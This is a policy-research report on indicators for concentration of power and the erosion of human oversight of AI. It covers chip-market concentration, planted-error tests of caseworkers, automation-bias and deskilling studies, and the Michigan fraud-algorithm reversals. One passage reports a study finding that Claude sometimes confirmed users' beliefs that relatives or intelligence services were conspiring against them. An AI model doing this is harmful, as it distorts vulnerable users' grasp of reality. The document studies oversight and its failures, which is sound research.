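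The framework is still useful for two reasons. It doesn't depend on a single score, because its authors doubt that the dimensions are comparable and plan to publish a profile of each actor and a written report alongside the numbers. It also treats some inequality as desirable, since governments should have more power than companies to make regulations. Its main limit for a wider review is that it defines concentration of power as a relation among human actors, which excludes influence that people lose to AI systems. The index could therefore track concentration of power while missing much of gradual disempowerment.

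### The metrics proposed for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues look at the matter from the other side. In *Gradual Disempowerment* they propose measures of how much people still influence each of three systems:

- **The economy.** They would follow labour's share of GDP and add AI's share as a category separate from both labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people.
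- **Culture.** They suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that people mainly create, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems have become. They also want tests of whether leading models can move people emotionally, write persuasively or create new ideologies.
- **Politics.** Here they list the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well ordinary democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

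Indicators could give early warning of feedback between economic and political systems. For example, they could track AI's part in lobbying, through which economic power becomes political power.

Most of these measures compare people with machines, so reviewers can learn little from them about whether a few people are gaining at the expense of the rest. If AI wrote half of all popular articles, one company might control all of that output, or a million users might each direct a little of it. Designers can adapt many of the measures by tracking who owns or instructs the AI. For instance, spending by unsupervised AI systems becomes an indicator of concentration once reviewers break it down by owner.

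The measures also differ in how soon anyone could use them. National accounts already include labour's share of income, but to measure AI's share, statisticians would have to decide how much of a firm's profit to credit to its software. The complexity of legislation is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because laws can grow longer for many reasons, and citizens with good AI assistants may understand a long law better than earlier generations understood a short one. A deeper difficulty, according to the paper, is that many of these systems have no external reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

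The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* aims to gather metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society, and puts them beside recent news about government, business and society. This is a sensible, inexpensive first step. The news may be less useful than the indicators, because the worry is about change that produces no single newsworthy event. With a dashboard, unlike a treaty body, nobody has to appear and explain why an indicator has changed.

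### Current figures

Most available figures concern hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Nvidia's share is lower when measured by computing power. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put it at about three-fifths in November.

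Prices probably explain part of the difference. Google designs its own AI chips, and *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the AI research group Epoch AI, values them at what Google pays its suppliers. Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Comparing chips by value can therefore understate the importance of those a company designs for itself.

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. For their share to rise that much, the five must have acquired more than 71 percent of the capacity added in between. The share of new capacity is the better indicator for early warning, because the share of total capacity changes more slowly.

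This estimate is hard to reconcile with that of Stead and Hobbs, who put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over two-thirds. Together, the two estimates would leave less than 5 percent for Meta and Oracle, yet Epoch AI counts Meta among the four largest owners. The two sources may measure different things. If a committee used one figure in its first review and the other in its second, it could mistake the difference between them for a real change.

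Indicators of chip ownership also don't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing capacity, so an ownership indicator counts that capacity under the cloud companies that rent it out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates use. By its estimates, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million. The ranges around these estimates overlap widely, so DeepMind may have used more. Still, OpenAI may well have been the largest user among the leading developers, though it barely appears among the owners. Leading labs do not yet use most of the world's AI computing capacity, but Epoch AI thinks they may take a much larger share within a few years.

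Spending, earnings and labour's share of income are broader indicators. The United States accounted for 75.7 percent of world spending on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026 and China for 8.7 percent, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). In *Smothering Heights* (2026), JPMorgan strategist Michael Cembalest calculates that 42 AI-related companies have generated 65 to 75 percent of the earnings, profits and capital spending of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since November 2022. Labour's share of income has moved much less. *Gradual Disempowerment* put it at around 60 percent of US GDP in early 2025 and described it as stable for over a century. A review would need a newer figure, but such a long, steady record would make a lasting fall easier to recognize.

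### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often summarize market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. Squaring gives more weight to large firms, so the index rises when one firm pulls ahead even if the number of firms stays the same.

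Nvidia has 83 percent of the AI chip market by value, so it alone adds 83 × 83 = 6,889 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of all firms' market shares. The other 17 percent adds 289 if it belongs to one firm and almost nothing if it is split among many small ones, so the index lies between 6,889 and 7,178. Under the US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, and a single firm with a share of about 42.5 percent is enough to exceed that level.

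The result depends heavily on how the market is defined. In China, Nvidia had 34 percent of the market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Eastmoney's *JPMorgan Analyst: Nvidia's Share of AI Compute Contracts Falls from 83% to 39%* (2026) reports Cembalest's estimates for a market that includes only the computing capacity leading labs have already arranged to buy: Nvidia has 39 percent, Broadcom 24, Google 16, AMD 15 and Amazon 6. The table compares the lowest possible value of the index for each market.

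| Market | Known shares | Lowest possible index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips by value, first quarter of 2026 | Nvidia 83% | 6,889 |
| Supply of AI computing power, November 2026 | Nvidia about 60% | about 3,600 |
| Future computing capacity that leading labs have arranged to buy, November 2026 | All five suppliers | 2,614 (exact) |
| AI chips for data centres in China, first half of 2026 | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% | 1,940 |
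| Ownership of AI computing capacity, end of 2025 | Five firms 71% together | 1,008 |

The last row shows how two reasonable summaries can give different impressions of concentration. "Five firms own 71 percent" sounds alarming, but the index stays well below 1,800 if the five are about equal and everyone else is small. Unequal shares among the five would raise it. A designer should therefore choose the boundary and the formula before seeing the figures. Otherwise, the government or company under review will argue for whichever version suits it.

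These numbers all describe markets and don't measure political power. Nvidia is the dominant seller, but a government could still limit what it sold and to whom, since Nvidia and AMD have designed chips for China around US export controls (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*). Nvidia's customers also have power over it. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, puts the largest cloud companies' purchases at $60.1 billion in a single quarter, while they design chips to replace Nvidia's. Nvidia and its customers therefore have power over each other, which the pairwise approach of Kim and colleagues can record and a market share can't.

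Firms can also hold political power in a market with a low index. Ten equal firms score only 1,000, but they can jointly fund a lobbying campaign and stop a law they all dislike. A high score also has limited consequences, because the guidelines concern mergers and a firm can reach an 83 percent share without merging, by selling better chips.

Reviewers could measure political power more directly by keeping a record of disputes. They would list laws, contracts and court orders that large AI companies or governments opposed, choosing the cases before anyone knew the result, and note who got their way. This is a rough measure of what Kim and colleagues call degree. It would miss cases in which an actor is strong enough to keep an issue off the agenda, such as when nobody dares to introduce a bill. The obvious way to find these cases is to interview legislators and officials about what they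 decided not to attempt, though this would be less objective than OHCHR prefers.

### When shares fall but dependence grows

The headline drop in Nvidia's share from 83 to 39 percent compares two different measures, so a reviewer can't conclude from it that concentration is falling. Cembalest's 83 percent is Nvidia's share of all AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025, while the 39 percent covers only future purchases by leading labs.

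Even a real fall in concentration among chip designers would not show whether buyers still depend on one manufacturer, because several designers may have their advanced chips made in the same factories. If TSMC makes 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, it alone adds 8,100 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of chip manufacturing, however many companies sell the chips. A buyer who replaces one designer with four others gains some bargaining power over designers but little protection against disruptions in Taiwan.

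Finance can create dependence too. In *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, Michael Parekh (2026) cites a count by the news site The Information that put Nvidia's guarantees and other commitments in support of new data centres at as much as $164.5 billion as of its July quarter. They include agreements to pay landlords if tenants default and promises to buy capacity. A small cloud company that needs such a guarantee to build may hesitate to fill the building with a competitor's chips. Nvidia could therefore lose market share while these companies came to depend on it more.

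Reviewers could measure an AI supplier's power by how hard it would be for users to leave. They could ask each large user how many months it would need to move its work to another supplier, and what would stop in the meantime. If the answer rose from three months to twelve, the user would have become more dependent on the supplier, even if the supplier's market share had fallen. Companies may exaggerate or guess, so reviewers should ask for evidence from an actual trial of switching.

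### When separate firms have common owners

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index treats every firm as independent. Five firms with 20 percent of the market each score 2,000, but if one investor controls all five, 10,000 would be a more accurate score. Partial ownership falls somewhere in between, because an investor with a tenth of the shares may have a board seat or no say at all.

Links of this kind are common in AI. Parekh describes an Nvidia investment portfolio worth nearly $100 billion that includes stakes in the competitors OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Owners* that outside investors or data-centre developers may jointly own some of the computing capacity it credits to a single technology company. It assigns ownership informally, to show who controls the capacity, and advises against using its figures for financial analysis.

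Reviewers can calculate the index twice, once with linked firms as separate and once with them as a single firm. For example, Broadcom supplies Google's AI chips, so a reviewer might combine Broadcom's 24 percent of the labs' future purchases with Google's 16. Their joint 40 percent would be slightly larger than Nvidia's share, and the index would rise from 2,614 to 3,382. The right value depends on how far the two firms act together, and the difference between the results shows how much that question matters. If the index passes the threshold only in the second calculation, the reviewers should look at the contracts and voting rights before they report anything.

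### When a government gains power through lawful contracts

Suppose a tax office, a border agency and a police force each hold an open competition for AI services, and three different companies win. Every contract is lawful, no supplier has a large share of the market, and the services improve. Within a few years, a small staff in the leader's office can combine the three systems, find almost anyone, and act against them without asking many other officials for help.

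The market indicators would show no change here, because the buyer has gained the power and the index covers only sellers. The structural indicators might even improve if the government had passed a new law on public purchasing. The process indicator in the table could also miss the problem, since it relies on examining contracts one at a time and each contract would pass. An auditor would have to examine what the contracts make possible together.

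One indicator proposed in the table is the number of officials whose cooperation a government needs, because Stead and Hobbs warn that loyal AI systems could make those officials unnecessary. If a large police operation required the consent of forty commanders at one review and four at the next, power would have become more concentrated, even though nobody had broken the law or changed the constitution. In terms of the AI Power Disparity Index, the main change would be that the government could more easily use power it already had.

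That indicator would be hard to collect. Security agencies keep their contracts and staffing secret, and a government that was gathering power would have the most reason to withhold them. Reviewers could ask for less sensitive information, such as the number and total value of secret AI contracts, and have a legislative committee check it. They could also look at suppliers' freedom to set conditions. Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" for risks of this kind. A dispute at least shows that a supplier could still object. Fewer disputes could mean that the two sides had agreed on sensible limits, or that suppliers had stopped trying to set any. Reviewers would have to read the contracts to know which.

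## Choosing indicators for the erosion of human oversight

Human oversight is people's practical ability to understand, correct or stop decisions made by or with AI. An official whose cooperation a government needs can refuse an unlawful order, and can also notice and correct a wrong decision. This second ability may fade even if nobody gains power and every post stays filled. Public benefits are a good case for working out how to measure oversight because agencies make many benefit decisions and keep records of them, the law often supplies a right answer, and at least one agency has already failed on a large scale.

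Suppose that an agency's AI system recommends whether to pay a claim, refuse it or accuse the claimant of fraud, and that a caseworker has the final say. OHCHR's three types of indicator then look like this:

| Type | Indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Legal right to have a person review the decision | Few claimants may use the right |
| Process | Share of decisions that a person reviews | A review can consist of one click |
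| Process | Minutes per case | Caseworkers can spend the time on routine checks that would not reveal an error |
| Process | Claims per caseworker | A rise may mean better software or less care |
| Process | Share of AI recommendations that caseworkers override | The rate falls when the AI improves, and also when caseworkers stop checking |
| Outcome | Share of wrong decisions that people catch and correct | Nobody knows how many decisions were wrong unless someone looks for them |

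The structural and process indicators are fairly easy to collect, but all of them can hold steady or improve while oversight gets worse. The outcome indicator comes closest to measuring the quality of oversight itself, but it takes the most effort to measure.

### A right to human review that few people use

Many governments already promise human oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and most of these give people the right to request human intervention afterwards. Fourteen stress the official's discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines this precisely.

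Michigan's experience shows that legal protections can reveal little about how much human oversight actually takes place. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify fraud and set penalties. Federal due process requirements prohibit cutting human review of fraud charges, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020), and claimants could also appeal. A structural indicator would therefore have shown both protections in place throughout that period.

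The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017), in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, reported that appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from this period, only about 7 percent of the total, and that claimants had not appealed the other 62,784. When the agency re-examined the cases that were not appealed, it reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the program had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that the program had referred to an investigator. In all, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent of those it re-examined. Most of the claimants in the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud.

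Investigators seem to have helped, since the rate was lower for referred cases, though the program may have sent them different kinds of cases. The review still overturned more than four in ten of the findings in referred cases, and an indicator that counted decisions with human involvement would have recorded all of them as overseen. Green argues that a right to review is weak because it places the burden on individuals after the harm, and many people lack the means or the knowledge to use it.

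A better structural indicator would cover the caseworker's position as well as the claimant's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight, including training with cases known to be wrong and no career penalty for overriding the system where managers measure throughput. A reviewer can check both by reading the training materials and the staff targets. A caseworker who has to close 40 claims a day has little time to override the system if each override takes half an hour to justify.

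### Why adoption and override rates are ambiguous

David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that many proposed metrics don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost control in any important sense, and many people will welcome the extra work that gets done. Likewise, a benefits agency may use AI to draft every decision and still have caseworkers who know the rules well enough to correct the drafts.

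Krueger suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use an AI system. He also proposes asking whether people can predict important features of the system's behaviour. He gives the example of an artist, who is empowered if she can realize a particular vision but is doing something closer to curation if she picks from what an AI offers. In a benefits office, a reviewer could give caseworkers a file, ask what the system will recommend, and then ask which facts would change the recommendation. Caseworkers who can't answer are poorly placed to correct the system, though they may still agree with it.

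The override rate has the same ambiguity, although it looks like a more direct measure. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that a rate near zero may mean that clinicians accept everything uncritically. It may equally mean that the model is accurate, the cases are simple, or the workflow leaves no room to disagree. A high rate can mean that clinicians are tired of constant alerts. Overrides can also make decisions worse. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which inflated detention rates. Judges were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

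### How a planted-error test works

Krueger proposes checking for rubber-stamping by sending overseers examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. In the benefits office, testers would run this planted-error test by mixing files with a known mistake in the AI's recommendation, such as a refusal that ignores a claimant's disability, into the caseworkers' ordinary files.

Suppose the office decides 100,000 claims a year. In the first year, the AI is wrong in 10,000 of them and caseworkers catch 8,000 of the errors. If they never override a correct recommendation, the override rate is 8 percent. Three years later, the rate has fallen to 2 percent. The table shows two situations that would produce the 2 percent rate.

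| | The AI has improved | Caseworkers have stopped checking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Errors that caseworkers catch | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions that reach claimants | 500 | 8,000 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 200 | about 160 | about 40 |

A test with 200 planted errors can distinguish a good outcome from a disaster that affects sixteen times as many people, which the override rate cannot do. The test results for the two situations are sixty percentage points apart, and chance alone would move a result by only five or six points in either direction.

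Testers should also plant correct recommendations, since a caseworker who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that caseworkers catch, and *f* the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly override. The override rate *o* is then *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, which gives *e* = (*o* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*). With *o* at 2 percent, *c* at 20 percent and no wrongful overrides, the AI's error rate is 10 percent. If caseworkers wrongly override 1 percent of correct recommendations, the estimate drops to about 5 percent. Measuring a share this small takes thousands of cases, so the office should also have specialists decide a random sample of real claims from scratch.

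The planted files should be fictional or come from closed cases, and testers must remove them before anyone loses money. They should also be rare, because caseworkers who encounter an error every few files will check more carefully than usual. Two hundred planted files a year would be one file in 500.

### What an actual test found

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran an experiment in which 36 programmers each completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent defect", which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 79 percent of the failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at four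 or five out of five, so asking staff whether they feel in control would have missed most of these failures.

Time was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Minutes per case may therefore be a useful process indicator if reviewers compare similar cases, although the difference partly reflects the time it took to find and repair the defects. Counting clicks and keystrokes would not have helped, since participants who caught defects spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps reading or thinking.

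Other results matter for repeated tests. Success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so a slightly harder set of planted errors could look like a collapse in oversight. Testers need a stock of errors of known difficulty. Participants also improved from 28 to 51 percent after seeing their first-round results. That is good for the work, but an office that is tested often may not represent the others. Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed, though the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

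### Repeating the test, and paying for it

A test when the agency first installs a system says little about the same staff three years later. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this mathematically. He treats reliance as the share of a person's behaviour that follows an adviser's messages. In each period, reliance fades by a fraction *δ* and grows by a fraction *η* of whatever independence remains:

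new reliance = (1 − *δ*) × old reliance + *η* × (1 − old reliance)

For illustration, suppose a caseworker's reliance starts at 10 percent, with *η* at 3 percent a month and *δ* at 1 percent a month. Reliance reaches 35 percent after one year and 60 percent after three, and approaches 75 percent over time. Nobody has measured these values in a benefits office, and following good advice is not a failure. But the model shows why certifying only at the start that influence is within a limit can miss most of the change.

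Regulators have been slow to require such tests. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to enable overseers of high-risk systems to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. After an amendment this year, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from December 2027. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance checks to fall between a checklist and an empirical test of whether overseers detect wrong outputs. A checklist would record whether staff have had training and whether there is a stop button. It takes little effort, but an office could tick every box without detecting any wrong outputs. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for making the tests compulsory.

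Langer and colleagues also explain why regulators might hesitate to use empirical tests. The tests need people trained in psychology or a similar field, results from one setting may not carry over to another, and nobody knows how often to repeat them. Some requirements, such as fairness, have several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so testers may not agree on what counts as an error. Errors are easier to define in benefits decisions than in most others, because many planted errors can contradict the written rules. A reasonable compromise would be to use the checklist everywhere and the planted errors in a random sample of offices.

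### What the test misses

A commenter on Krueger's post, who had written a paper on failures of oversight, thought the test was a good idea but noted that it will focus on errors that testers expect and can easily produce. If the AI and the testers misread a regulation in the same way, the testers will score the wrong answer as correct. Caseworkers may be especially likely to trust an AI tool's reading of regulations. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. According to a public register of algorithms, the caseworker has the final say, but caseworkers may over-rely on the tool because they believe that it simply "implements the law". An eligible person could then lose benefits even though a caseworker formally made the decision.

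The commenter also notes that institutions may fail to act on errors their staff have correctly identified. Managers may fear that admitting a fault will expose them to lawsuits, or may just be slow. A caseworker in such an office could pass every planted-error test while uncorrected faults went on harming claimants. Reviewers can check for this by following a sample of confirmed errors and recording how long the agency took to correct each claim, find other claims with the same fault, and repay the money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automated fraud decisions in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), but it did not announce the end of its review of the old cases until August 2017. By then, people with wrongful findings from the program's first months had waited more than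 three years.

### Evidence that people follow wrong advice

Experiments with professionals have found the weakness that a planted-error test is meant to detect. At the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. Participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whichever system it came from. They rejected many recommendations, so their override rate would have looked healthy, but they rejected the discriminatory system's advice no more often than the fair system's.

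Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 and 20 percent correctly. Training doesn't guarantee protection either. In a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice from a language model made physicians' reasoning less accurate, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

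Other evidence is more favourable. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomized trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which child protection workers decided which families to investigate. Giving workers access to an algorithm reduced hospitalizations related to maltreatment, and the analysis suggests that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. The workers' notes suggest that the algorithm shifted their attention to information that complemented its own. Whether human review adds anything seems to depend heavily on the task and on what information the person has that the machine lacks.

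These studies show that oversight can fail among competent people, but not how often it fails across a country. The experimenters chose how many errors to include, and Sánchez notes that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that empirical research on oversight consists mostly of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. To get a national figure, a country would have to run its own tests on a random sample of the officials who make real decisions.

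### Evidence on the loss of skill

Oversight also depends on people keeping the skill to do the job themselves. The study that has caused most concern, by Budzyń and colleagues, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four endoscopy centres in Poland. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. But the study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the fall.

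A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Working without AI, the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 29.7 percent of procedures before that period and 30.0 percent after it. This trial followed the same doctors for longer, but it counted polyps rather than adenomas, and some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The two studies leave open whether routine use of AI causes a loss of skill even in colonoscopy. They provide very little evidence about a whole society, in which most people who use AI do quite different work.

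Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians perform without AI, a method other fields could copy, but stresses that nobody yet knows how often to hold them or how small a change they could detect. A benefits agency could ask caseworkers to decide a sample of closed claims without AI every year. If their accuracy fell from 90 to 70 percent, the agency would know that its staff were losing the ability to replace the AI or catch its mistakes, even if the decisions they made with it were still good.

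### "Who's in Charge?" and the people who consult AI themselves

Oversight can weaken outside institutions too, when people hand their own judgement to an AI system. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work outside Anthropic and also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Claude models rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" without the researchers reading it. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating.

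Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of reality, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In typical examples, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software, which made up around 40 percent of use. These ratings describe what a conversation might do to someone. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their values in 0.018 percent. Both are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may not return to say so.

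Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, and sharply around June 2025. A shift towards riskier subjects does not fully explain the rise, since the rates also increased within those subjects. But the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, and the researchers could not separate these explanations from the effect of new models.

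Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. User satisfaction is therefore a poor indicator of whether people remain in control, and it could rise as they lose control.

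The study can't establish how common the problem is in any society because it covers one company's consumer product and counts conversations rather than people. A hundred severe cases could all come from one person. It also concerns personal judgement, so a country could do well on this measure even if its benefits offices approved everything the AI recommended. The study is useful for a review mainly because Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales. Reviewers could apply the same scales every year to random samples of conversations from several companies, if they could get access.

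### Signs for legislatures, courts and auditors

Caseworkers are only one layer of oversight. Green argues that institutions should take on more of the oversight because individual reviewers are so unreliable. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify a new algorithm in writing and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on is effective. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. The table lists suggested signs that each institution can still exercise control.

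| Institution | Structural | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Law requiring approval before an agency uses AI to decide claims | Share of systems for which the agency published test results before approval | Share of systems that the agency changed or stopped after legislators objected |
| Courts and tribunals | Claimants' right to see and contest the reasons for a decision | Share of refused claimants who appeal; share of appeals in which judges could examine how the system reached its result | Share of successful appeals after which the agency also corrected similar cases |
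| Auditors | Legal right to inspect systems and plant errors | Share of systems audited that year | Share of earlier findings that the agency still has not fixed |

Legislators are often slow to notice a problem, and the clearest sign of their influence is what happens after they object. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early check in Michigan found 93 percent of the automated fraud findings it examined were wrong. Sander Levin, a member of the US Congress, called for a review of every such case. The agency later completed one and thanked him and the state legislature for drawing attention to the problem. Counting hearings would not have shown this influence, because a legislature can hold many hearings without changing anything.

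Courts need information before they can correct a decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In the *Loomis* case, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, with written warnings about its limits, although the court could not verify its method, which the maker protected as a trade secret. Rost finds no systematic way to report or investigate errors in algorithmic sentencing. He contrasts this with the US Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a database of harmful incidents involving medical devices and can order recalls. The comparison relies on Rost's ratings alone, but it suggests testing whether a country could count such errors by checking whether anyone has a duty to record them.

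Appeal statistics have the same weakness as override rates. Judges in Michigan reversed or changed 41 percent of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. This could mean that the agency decided badly, that only people with strong cases appealed, or, as the agency pointed out, that hearings brought out new facts. A fall in appeals is just as hard to interpret, since claimants may be getting better decisions or may have given up. Reviewers can find out by re-deciding a random sample of unappealed cases, as Michigan eventually did.

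The most useful sign for auditors is a recurring finding, because a rising share of repeat findings suggests that an agency has stopped responding. In its reply to a 2023 audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) conceded that an external report had first documented many of the shortcomings in November 2020, and that auditors had recorded some of them again in January 2023. The auditors could evidently see the problems, so more inspections of the same kind would have added little.

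Auditors, judges and legislators may come to rely on AI for their own work, and they can become as uncritical of it as caseworkers. The same test applies to them. For example, someone could give an audit team files with a known fault, let the team use its usual AI tools, and check whether its report mentions the fault.

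## Setting baselines and benchmarks, and deciding what counts as decline

Suppose an audit team, working with its usual AI tools, finds 70 percent of the faults that testers planted. Reviewers can compare that with the team's earlier result, which is a baseline, or with the result it was supposed to reach by now, which is a benchmark. The choice can change their conclusion, since a team that has improved from 60 percent may still have missed a benchmark of 90 percent.

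The form of a benchmark also matters. In OHCHR's example, a state might undertake to vaccinate 90 percent of one-year-olds or to raise coverage by ten percentage points. A state starting at 50 percent could meet the second target and still leave 40 percent of its one-year-olds unvaccinated, while one starting at 95 percent has already met the first and can never meet the second. Missing a benchmark does not necessarily put a state in breach of the covenant. According to the United Nations, establishing a breach takes further investigation.

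### Riedel's procedure: targets by agreement

Eibe Riedel, a member of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, proposed that each state and the committee agree on benchmarks before the next review. CESR's *The IBSA Procedure as a Tool of Human Rights Monitoring*, a summary of his 2006 paper, describes how this would work. IBSA stands for indicators, benchmarks, scoping and assessment. A state accepts a set of indicators, proposes a benchmark for each, and negotiates the benchmarks with the committee in the scoping step. At the next review, the committee assesses the results against the agreed benchmarks.

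Riedel explained the scoping step at a workshop in Geneva in August 2010, and his slides appear in HURIDOCS's *Bridging the gap between human rights advocates and scientists*. A state would submit its proposals about two and a half years after its last report, and the state and the committee would have six months to settle them. One committee member would examine perhaps four to six benchmarks and ask UN agencies and civil society groups whether they were realistic. If any were too low, that member would negotiate with the state's diplomats in Geneva, who would need approval from their capital. Any benchmark still in dispute could go into the committee's written questions before the review. Benchmarked issues would take up 50 to 60 percent of the review meeting.

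Scoping exists because a state that sets its own targets has a reason to set them low. Riedel warned that it could then claim the committee's praise for progress of little value. The workshop's participants thought, however, that duties with immediate effect, such as non-discrimination, should have no benchmarks, because a government is not allowed to phase out discrimination gradually.

When a state misses a benchmark, the burden of proof shifts to the state, which has to explain why. Riedel accepted that there can be good reasons, such as a natural disaster, a pandemic or a war. The committee may then ask the state to keep the same target for the next period, while it may invite a state that succeeds to set a new one. This is a mild consequence, but it leaves the explaining to the government, which has most of the information.

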